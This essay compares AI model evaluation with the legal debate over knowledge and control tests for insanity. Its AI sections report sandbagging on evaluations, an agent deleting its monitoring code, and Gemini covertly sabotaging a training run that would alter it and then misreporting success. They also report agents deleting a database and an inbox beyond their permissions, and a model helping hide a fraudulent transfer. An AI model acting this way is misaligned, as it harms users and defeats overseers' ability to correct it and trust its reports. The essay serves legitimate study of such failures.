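# Telling incapacity from unwillingness when an AI model fails or does harm

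## What an evaluator has to tell apart when a model fails or does harm

An artificial intelligence (AI) model can fail a test because it lacks the skill or despite having it. It can also do damage without detecting that anything is wrong, or detect the problem and continue. The companies that build these models, and the institutes and researchers who test them, have to decide which happened, usually from a text record that fits more than one explanation. Courts face a very similar question about people. Since 1843, judges and forensic psychiatrists have argued over whether offenders were unable to know what they were doing or unable to stop themselves, and whether any expert can tell.

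Suppose a company lets an AI coding agent edit its software, and an engineer finds that the agent has deleted the code that monitors its actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on how to investigate such incidents, opens with this case. The agent may have misunderstood the file, perhaps taking it for something that slowed the program down. It may have deleted the code to stop the monitoring. Or it may have had a rule against touching the file, and been able to repeat that rule on request, but deleted the file anyway because the rule didn't affect what it did. Researchers have observed similar behavior in models on a small scale. The session log would contain the same command in all three cases.

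The right fix depends on the cause. The post suggests that a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough for a confused agent, but that an agent bent on escaping oversight would get around it. Aditya and Gerson, who investigated suspicious acts by several models, begin with a nearly identical case, in which the agent puts a bug in the monitoring code. They also stress that scheming and confusion need different fixes.

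### How a model comes to be deleting files

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. They then train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by rewarding outputs that people approve or that pass automatic checks. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so a developer can't find out why the file was deleted by looking up the instruction responsible.

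Whoever runs the model steers it with a prompt, the text it receives before it answers. A company usually puts its standing instructions in a "system prompt", and the user's request follows. To turn the model into an agent, developers wrap it in software that gives it tools, such as a mailbox or a command line, and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes the next command. In a long session, this text can become too long for the model to take in at once. The software then compresses the earlier part into a summary, which is called compaction, and the summary can omit an instruction.

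Many models write out reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act, and investigators generally read it first. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on establishing why a model did something alarming, treats the chain of thought as a rich source of hypotheses but warns that it does not always reflect what drove the behaviour.

There are two main kinds of evaluation, or test, of a model. Capability evaluations test what a model can do. Alignment evaluations have to establish whether it actually will misbehave, as *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains. But either kind of result can reflect what the other kind is meant to test. A low capability score can come from a model that held back, and an alarming alignment result can come from one that was confused.

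### When a model fails a task

An evaluator has to tell whether the model was unable to succeed or unwilling to. A capability failure is a bad result caused by a lack of skill or understanding. Sandbagging is a model's deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two experiments on sandbagging. In one, the system prompt told a model to answer wrongly wherever the right answer might provide dangerous information, and the model missed questions that it answered readily under control instructions. In the other, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It scored lower than it did without that condition, and it stated in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform. The model in the first experiment was following an instruction, so its wrong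 answers are little evidence of any motive of its own, but both experiments show that a model can score well below its ability.

A model may score low on purpose for more than one reason. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports a close variant of the mathematics experiment, run on DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. R1 often took the document, which described the consequences of scoring too well, as an instruction to underperform, and it held back, apparently in order to comply.

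The nearest human counterpart to sandbagging is malingering, in which a person tries to gain something by faking or exaggerating an incapacity. For example, a claimant might fake memory loss to win compensation. AI researchers mostly describe sandbagging without mentioning malingering.

To find out whether a model could have done better, evaluators use elicitation, which means prompting, training or other work meant to bring out the model's best performance. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's early Codex models, counts a model as capable of a task if some technique can get the model to do it. The technique can include fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, as long as it draws on abilities already latent in the model and does not add new ones. Codex showed a mild form of unused ability when it wrote worse code after a prompt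 containing subtly buggy code than after clean examples. The gap grew with model size, and an explicit instruction to write correct code narrowed it only slightly. The paper's explanation is that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the text in front of it than as trying to help the user. A model can therefore be unwilling in this sense without scheming.

### When a model does harm

After a harmful act, an evaluator has to determine whether the model acted unknowingly, could not refrain, or chose to act. The act was a mistake if the model did not realise it was causing harm or going against what its users wanted. It was a misaligned choice if the model knew the act went against what its users or developers wanted and proceeded anyway. Criminal law has two tests that draw similar distinctions. The knowledge test is whether a defendant was able to know what he was doing and that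 it was wrong. The control test is whether a defendant who knew the act was wrong was able to refrain from it. The AI papers discussed here do not make this comparison, though *If we had a misalignment warning shot* compares its investigations to the forensic analysis of DNA and ballistics.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the clearest candidates for a misaligned choice in the recent literature. Its simulation placed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in a fictional research project whose next experiment would strip a model of its internal representations of introspection. Gemini's earlier objections were on file, and the project lead had overruled them. In one run, Gemini reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the team, who would restart it. It instead planted a file of zeros that let the training run finish normally while changing nothing,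 reported success, and admitted the substitution only when the lead asked direct questions. Over 20 runs, Gemini interfered covertly in 11 and openly in 8. The researchers were looking for such failures, and Gemini remarked in 12 runs that the situation might be a test. But it made no such remark in the run described here. In its reasoning there, it identified who would object and planned around them, although it could have refused or protested openly.

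In a contrasting incident from February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, although she had told it to ask before acting on her email, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune*. According to Yue's account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent had lost the instruction during compaction. If so, the rule was no longer in the text the agent was reading when it acted.

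Most real incidents are harder to classify than either. In April 2026 a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem while working in a test environment for PocketOS, a small software company. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and the backups. The hosting provider later restored the data. When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. It also wrote, "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it," according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The first statement points to a broken rule and the second to ignorance, but the agent wrote both afterward for an angry customer.

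It can also be hard to tell what a model knew. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, a company founder asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to delete a spreadsheet line recording a $35,000 transfer to himself, and it complied. It had already read that line and a lawyer's instruction to hold off writing to investors, but it never wrote that it was helping to conceal a fraud. In a neighbouring run, the same model noticed that the payout figure was misleading and refused to send the notice. GPT-5.5 was therefore able to know, which is the legal test for a person, but it is harder to say whether it did know in the run where it complied.

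### Knowing the rule and breaking it anyway

Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reports that ChatGPT kept using em dashes after users told it to stop, until OpenAI changed the product. Hardly anyone would call that failure to follow instructions defiance.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this sort of failure under tighter conditions in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They gave gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small OpenAI model, a maze drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then went that way. They asked about the direction separately from asking for a move, so the correct answers show that the information was available to the model, but not that the model used it when choosing. They also estimated how much value the model lost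 by not taking the best available action, judged by its own apparent beliefs and preferences. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. The model came closer to acting on what it knew when it could reason first, so a claim that it "could not" do so is about the test conditions as much as the model.

The pattern extends beyond one small model. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a "knowing-doing gap" in Google's Gemma2 27B, which correctly worked through a standard rule for choosing among uncertain options 89% of the time but did not reliably act on the result. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested eighteen systems on 19,663 situations taken from agents' work. For each situation, they asked what to do next and, separately, factual questions such as whether the last action had succeeded.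 Among the six most accurate systems, 73–85% of the wrong actions occurred in situations where the system answered every factual question correctly.

Those questions might have missed a fact that mattered, so Li and colleagues also built situations in which the facts they asked about were enough to determine the right action. Models that could read every fact, and could decide perfectly when given the facts, still scored 20 to 45 percentage points lower when they had to do both from the raw record, so the failure was in combining the two steps.

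### The cases side by side

Crossing what the agent knew with whether it could have done otherwise gives four cells.

| | Could not have done otherwise | Could have done otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| **Did not know** | *Person:* a sleepwalker knocks over a lamp. *Model:* Yue's agent deletes her email after compaction has removed the instruction to ask first. | *Person:* a guest leaves a party in someone else's identical coat. *Model:* DeepSeek R1 takes a document for an order to score badly, and does. |
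| **Knew** | *Person:* a concertgoer gets hiccups during the slow movement. *Model:* gpt-oss-20b reports that a direction is blocked and goes that way. | *Person:* a driver parks in a disabled bay to save a short walk. *Model:* Gemini 3.1 Pro swaps in a file of zeros and reports success. |

The model cases are harder to place in a single cell than the human cases. Losing an earlier instruction doesn't explain why Yue's agent also ignored her repeated commands to stop. Almost the only evidence for putting gpt-oss-20b in the "could not" column is that it did not. The PocketOS agent could go in three of the four cells, depending on which of its statements one believes.

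People in both law and AI research disagree over which questions are worth asking in such cases. One camp in law holds that a court should ask about both knowledge and control, because a person can lose either without the other. Its opponents would ask only about knowledge, because they think nobody can reliably tell an impulse the defendant could not resist from one the defendant simply did not resist. In AI research, *Model Incrimination* argues that an investigator can find a model's motive by experiment, forming hypotheses from the chain of thought and then changing the model's surroundings to test them. This work is now known as model forensics. Other evaluators would measure the most that a model can do and plan around that, whatever its motives. There are also doubts about whether a motive always exists. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether failing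 systems pursue unintended goals or just take nonsensical actions that serve no goal.

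## The case for asking about both knowledge and control

Lawyers who want courts to ask about both knowledge and control start from fairness. Nobody can follow a rule without understanding what it requires and being able to act on that understanding. Blame therefore requires both abilities, and a person has an excuse if illness takes away either one. *Challenges to "A Most Dangerous Doctrine" or a "Fantastic Theory" of Volitional Insanity* (Bastani and Gavaghan, 2016) makes this argument against the law of New Zealand, under which courts ask only about knowledge. It relies mostly on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought punishment fair only for people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to do otherwise. Hart counted understanding, reasoning and control of one's conduct among the capacities required.

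A defendant who pleads loss of control in this sense claims that a mental illness left him unable to hold back, even though he moved his own limbs, knew what he was doing and usually had a purpose. Courts treat muscle spasms and sleepwalking differently, holding that no voluntary act took place. Loss of control is a weaker kind of inability than a spasm, and much harder to prove.

### From M'Naghten to "substantial capacity"

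In January 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, a Glasgow wood-turner, shot Prime Minister Sir Robert Peel's private secretary, Edward Drummond, whom he mistook for Peel. M'Naghten believed that Peel's party, the Tories, followed him day and night and wanted him dead, and he had already asked the police and his member of parliament for help (Garvey 2018, *Agency and Insanity*). The defence presented medical evidence, the Crown offered none to rebut it, and the jury acquitted M'Naghten. A jury had earlier acquitted as insane a gunman who targeted Queen Victoria, and she now had the House of Lords ask the judges to state the law.

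Under their answer, the M'Naghten rules, courts presume that every defendant is sane unless the defence proves that he was "labouring under such a defect of reason, from disease of the mind" that he did not know what he was physically doing, or did not know that it was wrong. A woman who squeezes someone's neck believing it is a lemon meets the first condition.

Garvey points out that the 1843 wording concerns what the accused knew, while modern versions concern what he was able to know. He writes only about people, but the modern question would be much easier to answer about GPT-5.5 and the spreadsheet line it deleted.

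Neither half of the rule covers a person who knows that an act is wrong but cannot stop. Isaac Ray, an American psychiatrist, objected to tests of knowledge alone as early as 1838, and Alabama's highest court accepted the point in *Parsons v. State* in the 1880s. The American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law's *Practice Guideline for Forensic Psychiatric Evaluation of Defendants Raising the Insanity Defense* (2014) gives the court's two conditions. Mental disease must have destroyed the defendant's power to choose between right and wrong and to avoid the act, and the crime must have been the product of that disease alone. A defendant with even a little self-control left had no excuse under this test, which lawyers came to call the "irresistible impulse" test.

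The name suggests a sudden urge, and Judge David Bazelon's opinion in *Durham v. United States* (1954) attacked it for that reason. Monte Durham, on trial for housebreaking, had been in a mental hospital four times. A psychiatrist testified that Durham was of unsound mind but, if asked about right and wrong, "could give you the right answer." The trial judge wanted to know instead whether Durham knew the difference when it came to governing his own actions, and the psychiatrist said he couldn't tell how much the hallucinations and delusions had influenced them. gpt-oss-20b also gave right answers about its maze, and they leave the same doubt about whether its knowledge governed its actions.

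Bazelon thought the knowledge test rested on a single symptom, and that adding an irresistible-impulse test still left out illnesses marked by brooding. He quoted a British Royal Commission's description of a person with melancholia who comes to believe that only misery awaits his family, decides death would be kinder, and calmly prepares to kill them. Bazelon's court replaced both tests with the single question of whether the act was the product of a mental disease or defect. The new rule gave juries little to go on beyond psychiatrists' conclusions, and the court abandoned it in 1972.

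*Durham* only partly supports asking about both knowledge and control, because Bazelon didn't want courts to single out particular faculties at all. He cited the Royal Commission on doctors' reluctance to divide the mind into intellect, emotions and will. Two Australian legal scholars, Simon Bronitt and Bernadette McSherry, later used the same idea to argue against the control test. They argued that if the mind works as a whole, anyone whose control is badly damaged will also have damaged understanding, so the knowledge test will already excuse him. Bastani and Gavaghan reply that some impulse-control disorders, such as pyromania, leave knowledge intact. But courts have been unwilling to excuse people with these disorders. Donohue, Arya and colleagues, who studied insanity evaluations in Maryland, suggest that this is because the disorders involve repeated illegal and dangerous acts, and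 society mainly wants protection from them.

The American Law Institute, which drafts model laws, produced the most influential version of the two-question test in 1955. Under its Model Penal Code, a defendant is not responsible if mental disease or defect leaves him without "substantial capacity" either to appreciate that his conduct is criminal (or wrongful, in some states) or to conform his conduct to the law. By 1980 the federal courts and half the states used this test.

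The word "substantial" made both questions matters of degree. A defendant no longer had to show that his self-control was completely gone, as in *Parsons*, or that he had no idea what he was doing, which is rarely true even of people with psychosis. "Appreciate" also means more than "know." At the trial of John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan in 1981, the psychiatrist William Carpenter testified that Hinckley had "a purely intellectual appreciation" that the shooting was illegal but could give it no emotional weight. Park Dietz, another psychiatrist, answered that Hinckley had shown he appreciated the wrongfulness of his plans by hiding them and his guns from his family and his doctor. The two psychiatrists could agree on nearly every fact about Hinckley and still disagree about how much understanding the law required.

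Congress and many states dropped the control question in the 1980s. Seventeen states still had a separate control test in 2014, as did most of Australia.

### Patients who know and carry on

AAPL gives two examples of people who could be excused under a control test but not under a knowledge test. The first is a woman with an obsession that she is contaminated with germs whenever she leaves home. She feels compelled to undress completely and wash outside the house before going back in, although she understands what she is doing and knows that it breaks the law against public nudity. The second is a man on a psychiatric ward with severe mania that neither mood stabilisers nor electroconvulsive therapy has relieved. He keeps exposing himself to staff and patients, although he can explain that it is wrong.

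Some psychiatric evidence suggests that such cases occur in real life. Donohue and colleagues cite research on obsessive-compulsive disorder in which patients' insight was unrelated to how much control they felt they had over their compulsions. Because this finding is about felt control, it doesn't show that the patients who felt unable to stop really were unable.

The case for a control test is somewhat stronger for mania, because it has symptoms a doctor can observe besides the failure to stop. Without other evidence, it is circular to argue that a man cannot stop because he hasn't stopped. Mania also often responds to treatment, so a doctor can compare how the same person behaves when ill and when well. Supporters of the control test in Maryland stressed this, objecting that without the test the state would convict patients whose illness was among the easiest to recognise and treat.

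### How examiners judge control

An examiner usually meets the defendant weeks or months after the act and must judge whether he could have held back at the time. *Is this patient not guilty by reason of insanity?* (2006), published in the clinicians' journal *Current Psychiatry*, includes a checklist for this. The examiner should find out whether the defendant could have put the act off, whether he tried anything else first, what he feared would happen if he did nothing, and how likely and how soon that seemed. If he says he heard voices commanding him, the examiner has to judge whether they were genuine and whether he could have ignored them. Loss of control caused by rage or intoxication does not count.

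The article applies the list to Mr. B, who had stopped taking his medication and came to believe that his wife would be damned unless he killed her before sunrise. He knew that murder was illegal. He had taken his worries to a minister and to his mother-in-law beforehand, but neither responded satisfactorily. The article concludes that he had an irresistible impulse, because he had turned to others first and believed he had to act before sunrise.

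That conclusion is open to doubt, because people who look for alternatives and work to a deadline are acting for reasons. Mr. B's reasons were delusional, but he acted on them in an orderly way. The legal scholar Stephen Morse, whom Donohue and colleagues cite, distinguishes a person driven by an irresistible force from one who faces a dreadful choice with no reasonable alternative. Their example of the second is a man who believes that his neighbour's satellite dish is injuring him and smashes it, knowing that he shouldn't destroy other people's property. Mr. B resembles this man, which suggests that his trouble lay mainly in what he believed. His case could therefore support asking only about knowledge.

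Planning is also a disputed sign. Virginia's courts do not allow a plea of irresistible impulse when the defendant planned or prepared the crime. That rule would exclude the melancholic man in the Royal Commission's example, whose careful preparation was part of his illness.

The best-known test of control, called the "policeman at the elbow" test, is whether the defendant would have committed the act with an officer beside him. In *People of MI v Damon Andrew Jackson* (2001), the Michigan Court of Appeals traced it to an exchange in an English courtroom. A witness had testified that a prisoner killed a cat on an impulse he could not resist. When the judge asked whether the prisoner would have killed it with a policeman present, the witness said no. The judge then supposed that the impulse was irresistible only when no policeman was present.

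The Michigan Court of Appeals thought the two possible answers deserved different weight. If a defendant would have gone ahead despite certain arrest, that is strong evidence that he couldn't refrain. An answer that he would have held off proves less, because even people with very severe compulsions can sometimes wait until the officer has gone. The legal question is whether a person can control himself in ordinary life, where officers are seldom present.

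Jackson's case shows how hard it is to keep to that distinction. He had abused his son, and his expert conceded that he would not have done so with an armed court deputy in the room. The trial judge said that this made insanity difficult to demonstrate. The appeal judges held that he had given the concession too much weight, but they upheld the conviction. Jackson had said that he could control himself in front of other people, and he had taken the boy where the household would not hear. The judges thought that restraint lasting as long as anyone was watching went well beyond a momentary delay. They also took the expert's concession as evidence that Jackson knew the act was criminal. On this reasoning, a defendant who reliably resists a compulsion until he has privacy would find it very hard to win, although his is the sort of case that had led the court to distrust asking whether the defendant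 would have acted in front of an officer.

An expert in court can only imagine how the defendant would have acted with a policeman present. Someone investigating an AI model could rerun the session with a notice that a person is watching. The asymmetry these courts described would carry over to models, though none of the courts had machines in mind. A model that goes ahead despite the notice may be unable to refrain or may not realise that anything is wrong, while one that stops has shown only that it can refrain when watched.

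### What examiners found in Maryland and Virginia

Donohue and colleagues studied how often examiners in Maryland, which uses a version of the American Law Institute test, find one incapacity without the other. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2005, the state's hospitals evaluated 1,446 defendants who had already passed a first screening, and judged 416 of them not criminally responsible. Of these, 361 lacked both capacities, 44 only control and 11 only knowledge. These figures are examiners' opinions, and the study did not follow the cases to a verdict.

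The diagnoses in Maryland don't support critics' fear that a control test would excuse people with minor impulse problems. Psychotic disorders accounted for 57% of the control-only group and 62% of everyone else judged not responsible, and the two groups had similar rates of schizophrenia and of bipolar disorder. Every defendant with bipolar disorder in the control-only group was manic at the time of the offence. However, the control-only group faced murder charges more often.

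It is less clear that the 44 had lost control while their understanding stayed intact. Examiners most often gave delusional belief as the main reason, in 18 cases. Poor impulse control made up 14% of the main reasons cited, and mania 10%. Many of the 44 may therefore have been more like Mr. B than the manic patient on the ward.

The written reports do little to settle the matter. Donohue and colleagues checked the 44 control-only reports for ten factors that forensic experts consider relevant and found an average of 2.9 per report. Five factors are symptoms, and the other five concern what the defendant did or could have done.

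| Symptoms | Reports (of 44) | Conduct and choice | Reports (of 44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 28 | Evidence of planning | 18 |
| Mania | 18 | Feared consequences of not acting | 17 |
| Hallucinations | 17 | Whether he could put the act off | 5 |
| Disorganisation | 14 | Alternatives considered | 4 |
| Hallucinated commands | 7 | A hypothetical test, such as the policeman question | 1 |

The typical report mentioned about two symptoms and one fact about conduct or choice. A symptom shows that the defendant was ill, but the examiner still has to explain why the illness left the defendant unable to refrain. Some examiners may have asked more in the interview than they wrote down, but only one of the 44 reports recorded the kind of question that lawyers have treated as the classic test of control.

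Virginia's insanity law recognises two impairments of knowledge, being unable to understand the act and being unable to tell right from wrong, and one of control, irresistible impulse. Warren, Fitch and colleagues, in *Criminal Offense, Psychiatric Diagnosis, and Psycholegal Opinion* (1991), collected 617 sanity evaluations, of which 47 supported an insanity defence. Examiners found all three impairments in 20 of the 47, two in another 16 (typically the two knowledge impairments), and only one in the remaining 11, including five with impaired control alone. Warren, Murrie and colleagues' *Opinion formation in evaluating sanity at the time of the offense* (2003) covered 5,175 evaluations. Bastani and Gavaghan report that it found 57% impaired in both knowledge and control and 9% in control alone, presumably as shares of the defendants judged insane.

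Loss of control alone thus accounts for about a tenth of the people judged insane in both states (44 of 416 in Maryland and 5 of 47 in the first Virginia study). The share was 15% in an unpublished count from Ohio, made before that state dropped its control test in 1990, and 24% in a study of 164 evaluations by four psychiatrists. Bastani and Gavaghan take such figures as proof that the control test is not redundant, because these defendants would have no insanity defence without it. That follows if the examiners judged those defendants correctly, which the figures can't show.

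The large overlap is weaker evidence against the two-question view than it looks. A person who cannot appreciate that an act is wrong has lost the main reason to refrain, so an examiner who finds that incapacity will easily find a lack of control too. An examiner who has found one sufficient ground also has little reason to argue about the other. Both explanations fit Maryland, where only 11 of 416 defendants, under 3%, lacked only knowledge. In the first Virginia study, the share may have been as high as 22 of 47. Mental illness is unlikely to take such different forms in neighbouring states. The wording of the law probably explains much of the gap, since "substantial capacity to conform" covers far more people than "irresistible impulse," especially where any planning rules the impulse out.

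In Maryland, 405 of the 416 defendants would have qualified if the state had asked only about control, compared with 372 if it had asked only about knowledge. These figures also conflict with the common view of the control test as a small addition to the knowledge test. Better evidence that the two capacities can fail separately would have to come from the 44 defendants said to have lost only control, but for 39 of them the examiner did not record whether they could have waited.

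## The case for asking only about knowledge

Critics of the control test doubt that fuller reports would have helped. If the Maryland examiners had asked all 44 defendants whether they could have waited, they would have learned what each one said about himself and perhaps how he had behaved on other days. They would still have had to guess whether he could have held back at the moment of the crime. The critics therefore want courts to ask only what a defendant was able to know.

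### "Did not" and "could not"

The best-known statement of the difficulty comes from an appeal judge who kept the control question anyway. Patrick Byrne strangled a young woman in a Birmingham hostel and mutilated her body, and his lawyers argued that he could not resist his impulses to sexual violence. Since 1957, English law had allowed a defence of diminished responsibility, which reduced murder to manslaughter when an abnormality of mind substantially impaired the killer's responsibility. The trial judge in effect told the jury that an inability to control urges did not count as such an abnormality.

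In *Regina v Byrne* (1960), the Court of Criminal Appeal held that the trial judge was wrong. Lord Parker, the Lord Chief Justice, said that an abnormality of mind could affect a person's will power as well as his perception and judgment. But he conceded that the step from "he did not resist his impulse" to "he could not resist his impulse" was "incapable of scientific proof", so jurors would have to use their common sense.

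Barbara Wootton, a social scientist and magistrate, saw no reason to expect common sense to succeed where science had failed. For *The Problem of the Mentally Abnormal Offender* (1963), she read Home Office files on 199 cases in which the defence had pleaded diminished responsibility. About three-quarters of the pleas succeeded. Juries seemed to decide mainly on whether the defendant had a history of mental trouble, and sometimes out of sympathy. One jury accepted the plea of an army major who had read about his baby's Down's syndrome in the public library and then smothered the child, a verdict Wootton attributed to compassion.

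Lord Parker had called the problem insoluble in the present state of medical knowledge, and Wootton thought no advance in medicine would solve it. She argued that medicine might get better at predicting which people will control themselves, but it could never prove whether a man gave in "because he cannot or because he will not." Her reason was that scientific claims must be testable by observation, and "it is not possible to get inside another man's skin."

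That argument goes further than most critics of the control test want, since nobody can directly observe what another person knew, either. Wootton wanted courts to stop assessing responsibility altogether. They would establish who had done the act and then choose the treatment most likely to prevent another. She pointed out that experience can show whether a prediction about treatment was right, but not whether someone could have acted otherwise. Her argument is therefore strong support for rejecting the control test, but it gives no support to the knowledge test.

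Her argument also rests on limits that apply less strictly to AI models. Researchers can record a model's internal activity and rerun the model from the same point, but no one can do either with Byrne. Whether either would reveal what the model could have done is a separate question.

### From Hinckley's acquittal to a change in federal law

In June 1982 a jury found John Hinckley not guilty by reason of insanity. The public was outraged, and members of Congress introduced more than 40 bills to abolish the insanity defence, according to Donohue and colleagues. The American Psychiatric Association responded that December with a statement, published in 1983, that called the defence essential to the moral integrity of the criminal law but supported dropping the control test. It said the line between an irresistible impulse and one that a person did not resist was "probably no sharper than that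 between twilight and dusk." It also thought psychiatric testimony about control was more likely to confuse jurors than testimony about understanding. It added that most defendants who met the control test would also meet the knowledge test.

The comparison with twilight supports a weaker claim than Wootton's. The boundary between day and night can be blurred even though noon and midnight are clear cases on either side of it. The claim about confused jurors is more practical, and it depends on whether testimony about understanding is any clearer.

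The first major change in the federal courts came in April 1984, in the case of Robert Lyons, who was charged with twelve counts of obtaining narcotics by fraud. He said that medical treatment had made him an addict, and that the drugs had damaged his brain and left him without substantial capacity to obey the law. The Fifth Circuit (1984), a federal appeals court, ruled in *United States v. Lyons* that addiction alone was not a mental disease for legal purposes, though Lyons could offer evidence of brain damage. It then abolished the control test, though neither side had asked it to.

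The court's first reason was that most psychiatrists no longer believed they had an accurate scientific basis for measuring self-control. It quoted the law professor Richard Bonnie, who saw "no objective basis" for separating offenders who could not be deterred from those who merely had not been. The judges added that a person can believe in angels and still doubt that anyone knows how many can dance on the head of a pin. By that analogy, people who can't control themselves may well exist, but courts have no reliable way to identify them.

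In October 1984, the Insanity Defense Reform Act removed the control test from all federal courts. A defendant now has to show that a severe mental disease or defect left him unable to appreciate what he was doing or that it was wrong.

### Where the states and England stand

Most American states have no control test, but their knowledge tests differ. New York's statute, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Insanity*, excuses a defendant who lacked "substantial capacity to know or appreciate" either what his conduct involved or that it was wrong. The statute keeps the word "substantial" from the American Law Institute's rule but leaves out its control test.

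In Kansas, mental illness leads to an acquittal only if it left the defendant without the intent that the crime requires. A defendant who had that intent but could not tell right from wrong can be convicted, though he can raise his mental illness at sentencing. James Kahler, who had killed four members of his family, argued that the Constitution requires states to excuse people who cannot tell right from wrong. In *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), the Supreme Court rejected this argument six to three and left the choice of test largely to the states.

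Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, compared a man who shoots someone he believes is a dog with a man who shoots someone because he believes a dog ordered him to. Kansas could acquit the first but would convict the second, because he meant to kill a person. It would presumably have convicted Daniel M'Naghten too. An intention to kill is usually easier to prove than an understanding that killing is wrong, so if courts should ask only about what can be proved with confidence, it is hard to say why they should stop at the knowledge test rather than ask only about intention.

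England still applies the M'Naghten rules to insanity, and under them loss of control is no defence. A defendant charged with murder, however, can plead diminished responsibility. Since Parliament revised that defence in 2009, it has expressly covered a substantially impaired ability to exercise self-control. English juries therefore still have to decide the question that Lord Parker thought science could not answer.

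### Morse's argument that control is the wrong idea

Stephen Morse, who teaches law and psychology at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees that nobody can measure the strength of an impulse. But his main objection in *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness* (1994) is that the control test misdescribes what is wrong with the people it excuses.

Morse first argues that people can often avoid doing something even when it has a cause. A writer turns on her desk lamp because the room has grown dark, but she could have stayed in the dark. Expert witnesses often overlook this when they reason that because an illness caused a crime, the defendant could not help committing it. Everything people do presumably has causes, so if having a cause were an excuse, courts would have to excuse everyone for everything. In Morse's view, a man with a brain tumour that affects his behaviour therefore has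 no excuse if he still acts rationally.

Morse then distinguishes an irresistible physical force, such as the doctor's tap that makes a knee jerk, from a dreadful choice, such as the one a man faces when a gunman threatens to kill him unless he kills someone else. A man who obeys the gunman acts on purpose, and may even do so calmly. Many American states refuse to excuse him for a killing. If the law does excuse him, it is because expecting anyone to choose differently would be unfair. Nobody would excuse him for killing to avoid a broken arm, however terrified he was. Morse concludes that this excuse depends on what society can reasonably demand of people, so a court doesn't have to measure the fear.

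Morse thinks a powerful craving is much more like a gunman's threat than a tap on the knee, because it gives the person a reason to act. A compulsive hand-washer, for example, washes to relieve his distress. Morse would forgive him for leaving to wash his hands while his wife was telling him something important, but not while she was choking on her food, although the urge might be equally strong both times. Morse also knows of no evidence that the desires psychiatrists call abnormal are stronger than ordinary ones. A very greedy person who finds an unattended pile of money may feel as much pressure as a paedophile left alone with a child.

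Morse argues that most of the remaining cases are failures of rationality. A severely depressed mother who kills her children to end their suffering has confused their state with her own. Mania distorts how patients see themselves and the world. He even reads the policeman test this way. Someone who offends in front of an officer has either decided that the crime is worth the punishment, as a protester might, or is behaving irrationally. Examiners who ask what alternatives a defendant saw, or whether he planned the act, are also learning about his reasoning, even if they call it something else.

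Morse believes examiners can judge reasons far better than they can judge the strength of desires, because people work out one another's reasons every day. He admits that no conclusive study supports this and puts the burden of proof on anyone who disagrees.

His last step is the least secure. He accepts that there may be rare people who reason clearly and are still overwhelmed by a desire. He answers that wanting so badly to do harm must itself be irrational, but concedes that this may be circular. If any desire strong enough to excuse counts as irrational by definition, no case could show that control had failed in a rational person.

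Morse writes only about people, whom he contrasts with machines, but his idea of a failure in reasoning fits some model behaviour better than either legal test does. gpt-oss-20b had correct information about the obstacles in its maze, but that information did not guide its moves, and nothing suggests that a strong desire drew it towards the obstacles.

### Acting on a delusional threat

Morse applies his view to a woman with paranoid schizophrenia who attacks an innocent person because she believes he is about to attack her. He compares her with a police officer who believes, correctly, that she must use deadly force to defend herself. Both women want to survive, and he sees no reason to think that either wants it more. The patient's belief exerts no more force on her than the officer's does. The patient deserves an excuse because her belief is irrational, and her self-control is irrelevant.

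The knowledge test works well for this patient. She thinks she is defending herself, so she doesn't realise the attack is wrong, and a court can excuse her without considering whether she could have held back.

Other delusions are harder to handle with a knowledge test. The man who smashed the satellite dish and Mr. B, who killed his wife, both knew that what they did was forbidden, so they could be convicted under a strict knowledge test. Yet both held the sort of irrational belief that Morse thinks should excuse. His argument therefore supports asking whether a defendant was rational, which would excuse more people than asking whether he knew that his act was wrong.

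Where the law has only the strict version, a control test gives such people another way to be excused, even if their problem isn't a lack of control. That may explain why delusions were so common among Maryland's control-only cases.

One remedy is to read the knowledge test more broadly. Douglas Mossman, a psychiatrist, argues in *United States v. Lyons* (1988) that the Fifth Circuit made the right decision for the wrong reasons. He objects that talk of impulses taking control of a person differs little from talk of demons. He would keep the word "appreciate" but have it cover the whole process of weighing an act, which requires knowing the facts, knowing right from wrong, and being able to put the two together. On that reading, the man with the satellite dish has a reasonable chance of acquittal. But Mossman grants that the court probably meant something narrower.

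### Whether knowledge is easier to judge

Judge Alvin Rubin (1984), dissenting in *Lyons* for himself and one other Fifth Circuit judge, rejected the idea that courts can judge knowledge more safely than control. He pointed out that jurors routinely infer states of mind they can't observe directly, such as whether a defendant meant to do what he did, made an honest mistake or gave in to a threat. An inability to appreciate that an act is wrong is just as hard to observe. If psychiatrists have nothing useful to say about control, Rubin argued, the jury has less evidence, but it still has to decide whether the defendant deserves blame.

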